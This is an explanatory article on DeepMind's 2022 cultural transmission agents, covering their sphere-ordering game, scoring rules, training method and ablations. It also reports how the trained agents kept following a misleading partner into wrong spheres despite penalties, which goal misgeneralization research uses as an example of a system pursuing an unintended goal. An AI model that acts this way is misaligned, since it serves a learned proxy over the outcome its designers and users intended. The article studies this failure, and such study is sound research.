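# Cultural transmission agents that follow a partner even when it misleads them

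## What were the agents asked to do?

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, trained software agents to move around a simulated three-dimensional world and touch coloured spheres in a particular order. The researchers did not tell the agents the order, but the agents usually shared the world with a partner that knew it, and they learned to follow this partner from sphere to sphere. The agents earned points only for their own correct visits, not for following. After training, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agents followed it anyway, and their scores fell below zero, even though they received every lost point as an input.

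Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) built the agents and described them in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They published a peer-reviewed version in Nature Communications as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). They use "cultural transmission" to mean passing knowledge from one individual to another, as when somebody copies a recipe from a television programme. The team wanted agents that could learn a new skill from a person in real time, partly to make them more useful around people and partly because watching somebody competent is an efficient way to solve problems that are hard to solve by trial and error.

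The team was not looking for a safety failure. Edward Hughes, a team member, pointed out the behaviour to colleagues who study how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made it their running example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note in a shorter account on DeepMind's website, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, that nobody had designed the agents to behave this way.

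### Terms from reinforcement learning

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. On each small time step, the agent receives an observation from its sensors and returns an action, which here is a movement of its simulated body. The simulation then advances by one step and issues a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero.

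An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In these agents, the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy collects more reward. It proceeds in episodes, which are single runs of the task that last 1,800 steps. At the end of each episode, the simulation wipes the agent's memory of what has happened, creates a new task and places the agent at a random spot.

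Reward that comes sooner counts for a little more than reward that comes later. Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards on successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below one. Bhoopchand and colleagues set it at 0.99387. At that setting a point that lies about 113 steps ahead is worth half as much as a point now, so the training does favour some patience, though a limited amount of it.

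Any learner of this kind faces a trade-off between exploration (trying things whose results it cannot yet predict) and exploitation (using what it has already learned). In the sphere game, an agent loses points for wrong attempts, so exploring can lower its score.

Reward plays a different part during and after training. During training, rewards drive changes to the network's weights, so behaviour that led to more points becomes more likely. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the agent. A penalty during the test can't change the weights. It is only one more number in what the agent observes, and its effect depends on how the frozen policy uses that number. The agent can still change its behaviour between step 10 and step 1,000 in response to what happens, because the network has a memory that lasts the whole episode. But the habit of responding to a penalty has to be in the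 weights before the test begins.

A partner is the other player in the agent's world, either a scripted bot or a replayed recording of a human. An expert is a partner that knows the correct order of spheres and keeps to it. An anti-expert is a bot scripted to go to an incorrect next sphere every time. The agents trained with experts but not with anti-experts, so replacing one with the other is an instance of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations a system met in training and the ones it meets later. Distribution shift is common and often harmless. For example, the same agents trained only with bots but also coped with recordings of a human player.

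Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that nobody intended. The correct feedback distinguishes it from goal misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as training on an objective that fails to capture what the designers wanted. Whether the sphere game gave correct feedback depends on its rules.

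### GoalCycle3D

The game takes place in an environment that Bhoopchand and colleagues named GoalCycle3D. It is based on GoalCycle, an older and simpler environment in which players move on a flat grid. The three-dimensional version runs on Unity, a commercial video game engine, and generates its worlds automatically, so an agent almost never sees the same one twice.

The ground is a flat or bumpy square, 16 to 37 metres on a side, surrounded by a barrier the players cannot see. Some worlds have no obstacles, and others have two kinds. Upright obstacles are too tall to jump, so a player has to walk around them. Horizontal ones are 16 metres long, and a player has to jump over them or occasionally crouch under them. Both kinds block the view, so a player often cannot see the sphere it wants. It may also need to take a long detour to reach it.

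The spheres are large, each 6 metres across in a world 32 metres wide. The program places them at random without overlap and gives each a different colour from a set of eight. It also picks the correct order at random, so a sphere's colour is no clue to its place in the order, and the next sphere may well be the farthest away. After the last sphere the order starts again from the first, and a player keeps repeating it until the episode ends. Games have at least four spheres. The best agents trained on games with five, and Shah and colleagues also used five when they paired the agent with an anti-expert.

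An agent steers its avatar with five controls, which it can use all at once. They move the avatar forwards or back, move it left or right, turn it to face left or right, tilt its view up or down, and make it jump or crouch. The avatar has inertia, so it glides on for a while after the agent stops pushing.

The agent sees through a simulated version of LIDAR, the laser scanner found on many robots. On every step it sends out a 14 by 14 grid of rays in all directions, including behind and above. Each ray returns the type of the first thing it hits (terrain, one of the two kinds of obstacle, a sphere or another avatar), its distance and, for spheres only, its colour. A human player's screen shows roughly the area covered by the central 4 by 4 rays, in far finer detail, but the player cannot see in every direction at once as the agent does.

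Along with the ray data, the network receives the reward from the previous step. Bhoopchand and colleagues took this from earlier work on networks that use memory to learn within an episode, and it makes such learning possible here too. If the agent walks into a wrong sphere, the next observation contains a −1. The signal is brief, and the reward is zero on nearly every step because a player spends most of its time walking between spheres. To benefit from a −1, the agent therefore has to remember it, along with which sphere it had come from and which it had just entered.

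Human players see each avatar's running score in a box floating above it. The agent's rays detect only that an avatar is there and how far away it is, so the agent can't directly see whether the player it follows is gaining or losing points. But a follower enters the same spheres in the same order as its partner, so the agent's own reward is a good guide to the partner's quality.

The expert bot, by contrast, gets the correct order from the program. It finds its way with a standard route-planning tool and heads for the centre of each sphere, which makes it slightly slow because touching the edge is enough to score. Each player keeps its own score, and visiting a sphere does not use it up, so partner and agent neither compete nor cooperate. The agent's only reward for following is what it earns at the spheres, and the expert gains nothing from being followed. The agents came to rely on these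 bots through a training method that hid the expert for parts of an episode and included an extra exercise in tracking its position.

### The scoring rules

Bhoopchand and colleagues state the rules in the same words in 2022 and in 2023, and they are short:

- The first sphere a player enters in an episode gives +1, whichever it is.
- Each further sphere gives +1 if it is the correct next one, given the spheres entered so far.
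- A wrong sphere gives −1, and the player carries on as though that sphere were its first.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left gives 0.

A player may go around the cycle in either direction, so if A-B-C-D-E is a rewarded order, E-D-C-B-A is too. Once the player has gone from A to B, the only correct next sphere is C. After a mistake, the player may choose either direction again, because the wrong sphere counts as a new first sphere and both of its neighbours in the cycle are correct.

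Any of the n spheres can be the starting point, and the other n − 1 can follow it in (n − 1)! different sequences, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Two of these sequences are correct, one for each direction, so a random guess at the whole order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!. That is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six.

These odds apply to a player that commits to a complete order in advance and gets no feedback along the way. The game is easier for a player that learns from its mistakes. In a five-sphere game, a player with no direction yet has two correct neighbours among the four other spheres, so a random first move succeeds half the time. Once the player has a direction, only one of the four is correct. The player can also work out the order piece by piece, because every reward after the first shows something about which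 spheres are neighbours.

### Twenty spheres, with a good partner and a bad one

A small example gives a sense of what is at stake in the choice of whom to follow. Let the correct order be A-B-C-D-E and then A again, and let a player enter twenty spheres in all. (The scores below are this example's own arithmetic from the published rules, not measurements.)

A player that follows an expert enters a correct sphere every time and finishes on +20.

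Every sphere has two right neighbours and two wrong ones. For A, the wrong ones are C and D. Suppose an anti-expert starts at A and goes to C, E, B and D before returning to A. None of these five links belongs to the correct cycle, so a player that follows the anti-expert for twenty entries scores +1 for the first sphere and −1 for each of the other nineteen, a total of −18. This is the lowest possible score over twenty entries, because the first sphere always gives +1 and no later sphere can take away more than one point.

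A player that makes use of its penalties does much better with the very same partner. For five spheres there are twelve possible cycles, if a cycle and its reverse count as one. The penalties cut the twelve down quickly:

| Entry | Sphere | Reward | What the player can rule out | Cycles still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | nothing | 12 |
| 2 | C | −1 | A and C are neighbours | 6 |
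| 3 | E | −1 | C and E are neighbours | 2 |
| 4 | B | −1 | E and B are neighbours | 1 |

The last column is easy to check because every sphere has exactly two neighbours in the cycle. C cannot be next to A or E, so its neighbours must be B and D. E cannot be next to C or B, so its neighbours must be D and A. Together these give the chain B-C-D-E-A, which can only close from A back to B, so the correct order is B-C-D-E-A-B.

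The player has now entered four spheres and stands in B with a score of 1 − 3 = −2. B counts as a new first sphere, so the player can go in either direction from there, and each of the sixteen remaining entries earns a point. It finishes with +14, six points fewer than with a good partner. A player that never stops following the bad partner finishes with thirty-eight fewer than with a good one.

Waiting for the third penalty is slightly overcautious. After the second, when the player stands in E, two cycles are still possible, the true one and B-C-D-A-E, and A is next to E in both. The player could leave the anti-expert then, go to A for a guaranteed point, and guess between B and D. A correct guess brings its score to +16 and a wrong one to +14, so it can only gain by leaving early. The rewards therefore provide more than enough information, provided that the player can remember and combine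 it.

The deduction assumes that the anti-expert does not double back. Shah and colleagues describe their bot as always going to an incorrect next target, so it could pick either of the two wrong spheres each time. A bot that shuttled between A and C would fit this description. Its follower would also end on −18, but however long it followed, it would learn only that A and C are not neighbours, which leaves six possible cycles. To find the right one, it would have to stop following and test other links itself. If the bot does not double back, there is only one wrong route through the five spheres, the star-shaped one in the example, which the bot can run in either direction.

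With four spheres, the only wrong move from any sphere is to the one opposite it in the cycle, so an anti-expert can only move back and forth between two spheres. A follower can still work out the order from one penalty, because only one of the three possible cycles places those two spheres opposite each other.

A player could also choose spheres blindly, picking each time among the four it is not in. With no direction set, it has an even chance of +1 or −1, an average of zero. With a direction set, it has one chance in four of +1 and three in four of −1, an average of −0.5. In the long run, it spends three fifths of its time without a direction and two fifths with one, so it averages 2/5 × (−0.5) = −0.2 per entry. Over twenty entries, with the free point at the start, it scores about −2.6 on average.

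| Behaviour over twenty entries | Score |
|---|---|
| Follows an expert throughout | +20 |
| Follows the anti-expert for three penalties, then uses the deduced order | +14 |
| Chooses spheres at random | about −2.6 on average |
| Follows the anti-expert throughout | −18 |

Shah and colleagues give a different figure, writing that an agent that did nothing or acted randomly would usually get a reward of 0 or 1. The two figures probably describe different kinds of randomness. The player in the example above picks spheres at random but walks to them competently. An agent that moves at random will mostly fail to get anywhere, so it touches either no sphere, for a reward of 0, or the one it happens to be near, for a reward of 1. By either figure, aimless behaviour scores better than faithfully following an anti-expert.

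The slightly negative average for blind choice may also help explain why agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained entirely alone learned to avoid the spheres and scored nothing. Until an agent learns to use its rewards as clues, each extra sphere lowers its score slightly on average, so staying away is sensible. An expert removes this problem because an agent that follows it finds spheres that give positive rewards.

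### Do the published scores fit this reading?

The verbal rules are somewhat ambiguous, mainly about whether a player that goes from A to B makes a mistake by turning back to A. A and B are neighbours, and both directions are correct, so on a lenient reading turning back is another good move, and a player could collect points indefinitely by moving back and forth between two neighbouring spheres. On the stricter reading used above, the player has broken the direction it chose and loses a point. The estimate of −0.2 assumes the stricter reading, and would be zero under the lenient one. Whether the game rewards what its designers wanted also depends on which reading is correct.

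Bhoopchand and colleagues published scores for an expert bot that ran shortened loops, visiting only some of the spheres, in the correct order, before jumping back to the start of the loop. They used one representative game with four spheres and one with five, both in flat worlds without obstacles, and averaged the scores over twenty runs for each loop length.

Under the strict reading, the jump back at the start of each new lap costs a point and every other entry earns one. A lap of two spheres then nets nothing, a lap of three nets +1 and a lap of four nets +2, apart from the first lap, which has no jump in it. A complete cycle has no jump at all. If the bot enters about 20 spheres in a run of the four-sphere game and about 23 in the five-sphere game, as its scores on the complete cycles suggest, the predictions are these:

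| Game | Spheres in the loop | Predicted score | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four spheres | 2 | 2 | 1.2 ± 1 |
| Four spheres | 3 | 8 | 8.6 ± 1 |
| Four spheres | 4 (complete) | 20 | 20.4 ± 2 |
| Five spheres | 2 | 1 | 1.2 ± 1 |
| Five spheres | 3 | 9 | 8.3 ± 2 |
| Five spheres | 4 | 13 | 12.6 ± 2 |
| Five spheres | 5 (complete) | 23 | 23.5 ± 3 |

The complete cycles fit by construction, since the number of entries was taken from them. Only the other five rows test the predictions, and every prediction falls within one standard deviation (the ± figure) of the published average. The loops of two spheres rule out the lenient reading, because under it the bot would have earned twenty points or more by pacing to and fro, and it earned about one.

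These scores also show that the feedback favoured the behaviour the designers had in mind, which was to complete the full cycle. Doing so scored nearly twice as much as the best shortcut in the five-sphere game and more than twice as much in the four-sphere game. A three-sphere loop still gains points overall, so an agent could in principle have settled for behaviour that was only partly right. No rule rewards a player for staying close to its partner.

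## How did the agents learn to follow a partner?

The training method built on two earlier experiments in much simpler worlds. In the first, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (*Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) put a learning agent and an expert on a flat grid divided into rooms. For each episode, the program placed the goal in a random corner of a room, and the expert always knew where it was. The learner earned reward only when it reached the goal, and the expert ignored the learner.

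In the version closest to the sphere game, the learner could see only a small area around itself. It learned to look for the expert, get as close to it as possible and follow it to the goal. It did the same in a new layout of nine rooms without further training, but it had learned little about the rooms themselves. When the researchers took the expert away, the learner went only for goals already in view and otherwise stayed in its starting room. The researchers solved this by raising the probability of hiding the expert from 0.25 to 1 over the course of training, which produced an agent that needed no expert. They left it to later work to determine how good an expert has to be and how closely its aims have to match the learner's.

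*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) introduced GoalCycle, a two-dimensional predecessor of the sphere game. Agents moved around a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles that all looked alike. They gained 1 point for reaching a tile in the right order and lost 1.5 for reaching one out of order. The experts had to find the order by trial and error in each episode. Every agent changed from red to blue as it collected rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a learner could see how well an expert was doing.

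Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in this game, with or without experts present. In every run the agents settled for stepping on one tile, which always gave +1, and stopped there. Ndousse and colleagues trace the problem to the way such agents learn. In a common type of reinforcement learning, each update changes the network's weights in the direction

Σ R(t) × ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. R(t) is the reward after step t, and Σ sums over all the steps. If an agent watches an expert do something useful but earns nothing itself in that episode, every R(t) is zero, so the sum is zero and the demonstration does not change the weights.

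Alongside the main objective, training minimized an auxiliary loss, which measured the agent's error in predicting what it would see on the next step. The agent could not predict this well without anticipating the expert's moves, so its network learned to represent the expert even in episodes that brought no reward.

Most agents with this loss ended up scoring more than the experts they had learned from. They held back at the start of an episode while the expert lost points through trial and error, then followed it once it had found the order. But they also came to depend on the expert. One agent that Ndousse and colleagues tracked could solve the game alone early in training, but after about 500,000 episodes it had lost much of that ability and no longer explored without an expert. When the researchers switched the same agent to 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent shared ones, it kept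 the ability.

Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to train an agent that could watch a demonstration, lose sight of the expert and repeat what it had seen within the same episode, which neither experiment had achieved. They also dropped the colour signal and used experts that knew the order from the first step, so their agents never had to judge when a partner was worth following.

### Reward for the spheres, not for copying

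DeepMind's agents earned points only at the spheres, and they learned to follow a partner because an agent that followed entered more correct ones. They were not rewarded for copying, which is roughly how imitation learning works. In the simplest form of that method, designers record an expert and train a network to produce the same actions in the same situations. Any departure from the expert counts as an error, even if it works better. The sphere agents had no access to the expert's actions.

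Following can arise in this way only if the partner's behaviour reveals something the agent can't see for itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues show this by considering an agent that sees everything that matters, including the correct order, and learns a separate value for every action in every possible situation. They also assume that the expert's behaviour doesn't affect the agent's rewards. If B is the next correct sphere, going to B is worth the same whether the expert is near B or far away. Information about the expert can't improve the agent's choices, so learning to follow wouldn't earn it more reward.

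Two of these assumptions don't hold in GoalCycle3D. The order is hidden, and the expert's route reveals it. There are also far too many situations for the agent to learn each one separately, so its neural network has to treat similar situations alike.

The grid experiments fit this argument well. When the learner in Borsa and colleagues could see the whole grid and the goal, an expert made no difference to its final performance or how quickly it learned. When they hid the goal, the learner did clearly better with an expert. With the narrow view, an expert helped in the larger layouts even when the learner could see nearby goals, because the learner could use the expert's path as a clue to goals farther away.

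The argument rules out following in only one kind of world. It doesn't show that an agent short of information will learn to follow, and the ordinary agents in Ndousse and colleagues' study didn't learn to follow even though they were short of information.

Borsa and colleagues argue that an agent can always ignore its partner, so the best possible policy in a world with a partner is at least as good as the best one in the same world without a partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues repeat this argument. It is true of the best policy, but training may find a different one. Borsa and colleagues also assume that the partner's own policy stays fixed, since a change in the partner amounts to a change in the learner's environment.

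### What the training algorithm does

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agents with an existing algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). MPO trains the policy together with a critic, which estimates how much future reward an action will lead to.

MPO takes a situation from the agent's stored experience and draws 100 possible actions from the current policy. The critic estimates the value Q of each one, and the action receives a weight in proportion to

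exp(Q / η).

The temperature η controls how strongly the algorithm favours better actions. At its initial setting of 0.325, an action with an estimated value of 1 gets about 4.7 times the weight of an action with an estimated value of 0.5. MPO then changes the policy to take the heavily weighted actions more often. It limits the size of each change because the critic's estimates may be wrong.

None of these steps refers to the partner, but an agent that happens to follow the expert will often arrive at a correct sphere and receive +1. Over many episodes, the critic's estimates for following the expert rise, and the policy does it more often.

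### Memory, expert, dropout and attention

MPO alone was not enough, so the team added five components and named the agent MEDAL-ADR after them: memory (M), an expert (E), expert dropout (D), an attention loss (AL) and automatic domain randomisation (ADR). ADR sets which tasks the agent trains on, and the other four affect what it learns from them.

The agent's memory is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. It has 512 units, and the team calls its output the agent's "belief". The policy and the critic both use this belief, so it must contain anything the agent will use later in the episode. During training, the algorithm processed stretches of 800 steps, a little under half an episode. Bhoopchand and colleagues suspect that larger worlds would need longer stretches and a larger memory,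 because demonstrating the full cycle takes more steps there.

The expert is the scripted bot. Its speed and the time it spent out of view varied during training, but it always headed for a correct sphere.

Dropout switches the expert between visible and hidden with probability p at each step of an episode, as described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. In the main training run, p started at 20/1,800, which gives about 20 switches per episode, or one every 90 steps on average. The permitted range of p corresponded to about 2 to 40 switches per episode.

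An agent that can only follow earns little while the expert is hidden, but one that has stored the order of the spheres can keep collecting points. The ordinary reward for correct spheres therefore now encourages the agent to remember as well as follow. The earlier experiments had removed the expert for whole episodes, which teaches an agent to cope alone but not to remember a demonstration it has just seen. The agent could be storing the order of the spheres or simply a route across the ground, and the tests do not distinguish between these. To tell them apart, the team suggests moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping their order the same.

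The attention loss is an exercise in keeping track of the partner. From the agent's belief and its current action, a small extra network estimates where the partner is relative to the agent. The loss is the distance between this estimate and the true position, added up over the three dimensions:

|x − x̂| + |y − ŷ| + |z − ẑ|.

The letters with hats are the estimates. The true position comes from a special sensor that the policy can't read. Training uses the sensor only to score the estimates, so the agent doesn't need it afterwards. When the expert is hidden, the loss is set to zero.

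Ndousse and colleagues had asked their agents to predict the next step, but in a detailed three-dimensional world very little changes from one step to the next. Bhoopchand and colleagues tried predictions of past, present and future positions and found that the present worked best. They multiplied the attention loss by 10 before adding it to the main objective, because agents with a higher weight learned to make more use of the expert. (Its real influence also depends on how large the two quantities are to begin with.)

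The attention loss fills the agent's memory with information about its partner, which the policy can use if doing so brings points. The loss does not reward the agent for staying close, since the agent can satisfy it just as well by registering that the partner is thirty metres behind.

Some direct evidence of this effect comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell whether the expert was present from the 512 numbers in the agent's belief. The classifier relied almost entirely on a few of those numbers when the agent had been trained with the attention loss, whereas no numbers stood out in agents trained without it.

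### A measure of cultural transmission

A high score does not show that an agent has learned anything from its partner, since it may have found the order alone. The team therefore compared the agent's scores in three versions of the same task. In one the expert is present throughout (A_full), in one it leaves halfway (A_half), and in one it is absent (A_solo). With E as the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

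CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

The following table applies the formula to five invented agents, each paired with an expert that scores 20.

| Agent | Expert present throughout | Expert leaves halfway | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
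| Never scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 18 | 14 | 1 | 0.75 |

For the last agent, the calculation is ½ × (18 − 1)/20 + ½ × (14 − 1)/20 = 0.425 + 0.325 = 0.75.

The first three rows give the researchers' reference values: 0 for an independent agent, 0.75 for pure following, and 1 for following combined with full recall. The other two rows show cases that the metric can't distinguish. Both a very capable agent and a useless one can get 0, so the value only makes sense alongside the score. An agent can get 0.75 by following perfectly with no memory, or by following somewhat worse with a fair amount of memory. The researchers acknowledge this second weakness and tested recall separately because of it.

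### Four phases of training

The metric was most informative in an experiment without ADR, where the agent trained on four-sphere games in small, flat worlds, 16 metres on a side and without obstacles. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes one representative run, which went through four phases.

In the first phase, the agent explored and learned to move, and its score hardly rose. In the second, it learned to follow the bot, and the metric climbed to 0.75. In the third, it began to memorize the order while the bot was there and kept using it after the bot had gone, so the metric approached 1 and the score kept rising.

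In the fourth phase the score kept improving, but the metric fell back towards 0 because the agent no longer needed the bot. The agent tried spheres, used the results to work out the correct order, and then ran through the cycle more efficiently than the bot did. The researchers saw this experimentation only in agents that had first learned from a partner, never in agents that trained alone.

The small number of spheres probably helped. With only four, one mistake is enough to reveal the order, so an agent loses little by experimenting. An agent that experiments also does not have to wait for the bot or match its pace.

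The team could have developed this ability further but deliberately kept its later agents out of the fourth phase, citing "expediency". The project was about learning from others, and the researchers wanted a strong and general form of that skill first. They saw fine-tuning such agents to experiment as a promising next step. For the time being, they wanted tasks in which the expert always knew something useful that the agent could not easily find out, so that following the expert would keep working better than acting independently.

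### How ADR kept the agents dependent

The training tasks came from automatic domain randomisation, a technique OpenAI researchers used to train a robot hand in simulation before moving it to the real world. The program draws each task's settings at random from a range and adjusts the range according to how the agent is doing.

In the main run, Bhoopchand and colleagues let ADR control seven settings: the world's size, the density of each of the two kinds of obstacle, two terrain features, the bot's speed, and how often the bot appeared and disappeared. The program drew new settings every ten minutes. In some simulations, it fixed one setting at the edge of its current range and measured the cultural transmission metric there. If the average was above 0.85, the range grew by a fixed step. If it was below 0.75, the range shrank, and otherwise the range stayed the same.

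OpenAI's version used the agent's score for this purpose. The score would have been misleading here because players in a larger world spend more time walking, so even a perfect player earns fewer points. The metric largely avoids this problem by dividing by the expert's score.

A simpler experiment had already shown that the approach worked. In it, ADR controlled only the size of the world, which started at 16 metres and grew each time the metric passed 0.8, eventually reaching 37 metres. The agent went through the first three phases as before, but the metric then stayed above 0.7 and the agent never entered the fourth phase.

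The metric was never part of the agent's reward, so DeepMind did not reward copying. But the team adjusted the training tasks to keep the metric between 0.75 and 0.85, which indirectly selected for agents that did well with a partner and badly without one.

The rule might not have made an already independent agent follow the expert again. It makes tasks easier after a low reading, whether the agent is failing or has stopped needing the expert, and agents first became independent on easier tasks. The agents seem to have stayed in the third phase because new difficulties arrived before they had mastered the old ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues give a similar explanation, crediting the steady supply of new tasks.

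The main run lasted more than 300 hours. At the published average of about four million steps an hour, that is well over a billion steps. The algorithm used each piece of experience about 55 times.

### What happens without each ingredient

The researchers tested which ingredients mattered by removing each in turn and retraining the agent, a method called ablation. For each variant, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives the average of ten runs with different random seeds. ADR makes the tasks harder, which could have hidden the effects of the other ingredients, so the researchers tested those without ADR, in worlds of a fixed size with few obstacles.

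| What the team removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert, and with it dropout and the attention loss | Scores around zero; the agent avoids the spheres |
| Memory | Scores around zero; no cultural transmission |
| The attention loss | Scores around zero; the agent treats the expert as background noise |
| Expert dropout | Learns faster at first, but can't continue once the expert has gone |
| ADR, with settings drawn from the full range from the start | About half the cultural transmission of the full agent |
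| ADR, with the hardest settings from the start | Hardly learns at all |

The agents in the first row trained entirely alone. They avoided the spheres, so they missed even the free first point that the lone agents in GoalCycle had collected. The team attributes this to MPO's default exploration, which left a lone agent too risk-averse to discover that the game could be won.

The agent without dropout is the closest equivalent to the one in Ndousse and colleagues. It scored higher than the full agent early in training because it could always rely on the expert. When the researchers removed the expert and kept the episode running, the agent without dropout failed immediately. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several more periods of 900 steps, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

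The researchers call their ingredients a "minimal sufficient" set for cultural transmission. The ablations support this for their game, algorithm and settings, but following alone can arise with fewer ingredients. Borsa and colleagues' agent learned to follow without an attention loss or ADR, in a world where it was much easier to notice another agent and work out what it was doing.

### The finished agent with a human partner

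The final evaluation used recordings of a team member who knew the correct order and played each task alone. The program replayed these movements as the agent's partner, with collisions switched off so that the agent could not knock the partner off course. The test worlds were 32 metres across, larger than any in the agent's training. The four-sphere games were also new to the agent, which had trained with five.

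In empty worlds with four spheres, the metric reached 0.85 by the end of training. This figure comes from one representative run, not the average of ten, and the partner was always the same person. The agent did worse in the five-sphere tests.

The value of 0.85 does not determine how much the agent remembered. Assuming it earned nothing when it was alone from the start, an agent that matched the person's score while following would have kept scoring at about 40 per cent of the person's rate after the person left. If it reached only 90 per cent of the person's score while following, it would have kept up about 70 per cent of the person's rate from memory.

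## What happened when the partner led them wrong?

The human partner in the final evaluation and every partner in training knew the correct order. DeepMind's team first tried a misleading partner to check whether the agent really took its route from its partner. The cultural transmission metric can't rule out, for example, that an agent enters spheres more boldly whenever another avatar is nearby, without using information about where that avatar goes.

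### Did the route come from the partner?

The team borrowed a method from research on animals. In 1965 Dawson and Foss studied imitation in budgerigars using a task with two possible solutions. In experiments of this type, half the subjects watch one solution being demonstrated and half watch the other. If the subjects mostly use the solution they saw, they probably learned it by watching.

The sphere game suits this method because a player can go around the cycle in either direction for the same reward. The team ran pairs of episodes in which the expert went around in opposite directions. Each time the agent completed a correct cycle, they compared its direction with the expert's. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the directions matched in every completed cycle across all 1,000 trials. An agent that ignored the expert when choosing its direction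 would have matched about half the time.

The team counted only complete and correct cycles, so the result shows where the agent's route came from when it succeeded, but not how often it succeeded. It also doesn't show what the agent would do after an incorrect demonstration.

In another test, the researchers made the expert bot clumsy by adding more and more random noise to its movements, which they had never done in training. The agent spent 900 steps with the bot and the remaining 900 without it, in flat, empty worlds with five spheres. The researchers divided the agent's score for the whole episode by the score that a bot with steady movements earned in 900 steps. On this scale, an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and an agent that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

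With up to 30 per cent noise, the agent could still work out the correct route and repeat it after the bot had gone. With 50 per cent, it could still score by following the bot but no longer remembered the route reliably. Above 50 per cent, the bot moved too erratically to be useful.

This tolerance is useful in an agent meant to learn from people, who don't move like scripted bots. But the noise affected the bot's movement, not the order it was scripted to follow. A noisy bot was presumably still heading unsteadily for the correct spheres, so an agent that stayed with it would usually benefit.

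The agent was also better at following than at remembering in other tests. When both the terrain and the obstacles were well beyond what it had met in training, it followed almost perfectly but couldn't remember the route. The same happened in six-sphere games where the correct path crossed itself many times.

### Four episodes

To look at the copying more closely, the team plotted the paths of the agent and the bot in four episodes. In each one, the bot behaved differently:

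| What the bot did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Stayed away for the whole episode | Failed to solve the task |
| Showed a correct route for 900 steps, then disappeared | Continued on the correct route |
| Showed a correct route for 900 steps, then switched to an incorrect one | Followed the bot throughout, including into the wrong spheres |
| Showed an incorrect route for the first half of the episode, then disappeared | Followed the bot, then repeated the incorrect route alone |

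*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* uses these plots to argue that the bot's behaviour caused the agent's. The incorrect routes are particularly good evidence, because an agent could in principle have worked out the correct cycle from its rewards. The rewards count against an incorrect cycle at every step, so an agent that keeps repeating one must have got it from somewhere else.

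The plots also show how little the penalties changed the agent's behaviour. When the bot switched routes halfway through, the agent had already spent 900 steps with a correct demonstration. A demonstration of that length was enough for the agent to carry on correctly by itself in the episode where the bot disappeared. After the switch, then, the agent probably had no need to search for the correct order. It could have left the bot and continued on the route it had been following a moment earlier. (These are separate episodes, so it is not certain that the agent's memory held the route at the moment of the switch.)

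The change in the agent's rewards was also about as clear as the game allows. The agent went from steadily gaining points to steadily losing them when the bot changed its route. The losses in the second half of the episode roughly cancel the gains in the first, so someone who looked only at the final score could mistake the agent for one that had done nothing.

In the episode where a misleading bot disappeared, the agent continued on the wrong route even though it had nobody left to follow. Expert dropout had trained the agent to remember what it was shown and keep using it, so removing a bad partner doesn't necessarily stop the damage.

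Each plot shows a single episode, so the plots show that the trained agent could behave in these ways but not how often it did.

### From a limitation to a running example

The team first presented the repeated wrong route as a sign of faithful copying, but when discussing the agent's limitations they described it as a safety issue. They called it "objective misgeneralisation" and said it was unsurprising, since the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

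The source they cited for the term was a forthcoming paper by Shah and others at DeepMind, then titled "Objective misgeneralization: A consequential robustness failure". So the two groups were evidently in touch before the cultural transmission paper came out in March 2022. In DeepMind's public announcement of 3 March, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) summed up their work as a procedure for training an agent capable of "flexible, high-recall, real-time cultural transmission".

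The safety researchers' paper, which included the example Edward Hughes had pointed out, appeared in October with "goal" in place of "objective" in its title. Shah and colleagues presented the case to a general audience on DeepMind's website on 7 October 2022.

Shah and colleagues describe the sphere agent as a case found "in the wild". They designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they point out that such examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. The sphere agent shows that goal misgeneralization, as they understand it, can occur in a project with other aims. But they learned of it because somebody noticed something odd, and one such case can't show how often the failure happens.

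### The anti-expert test

Shah and colleagues paired the finished MEDAL-ADR agent with three scripted bots: an expert, an anti-expert and one that behaved randomly. The worlds were 32 metres on a side and contained five spheres and both kinds of obstacle. They also switched off expert dropout, so the partner stayed for the whole episode.

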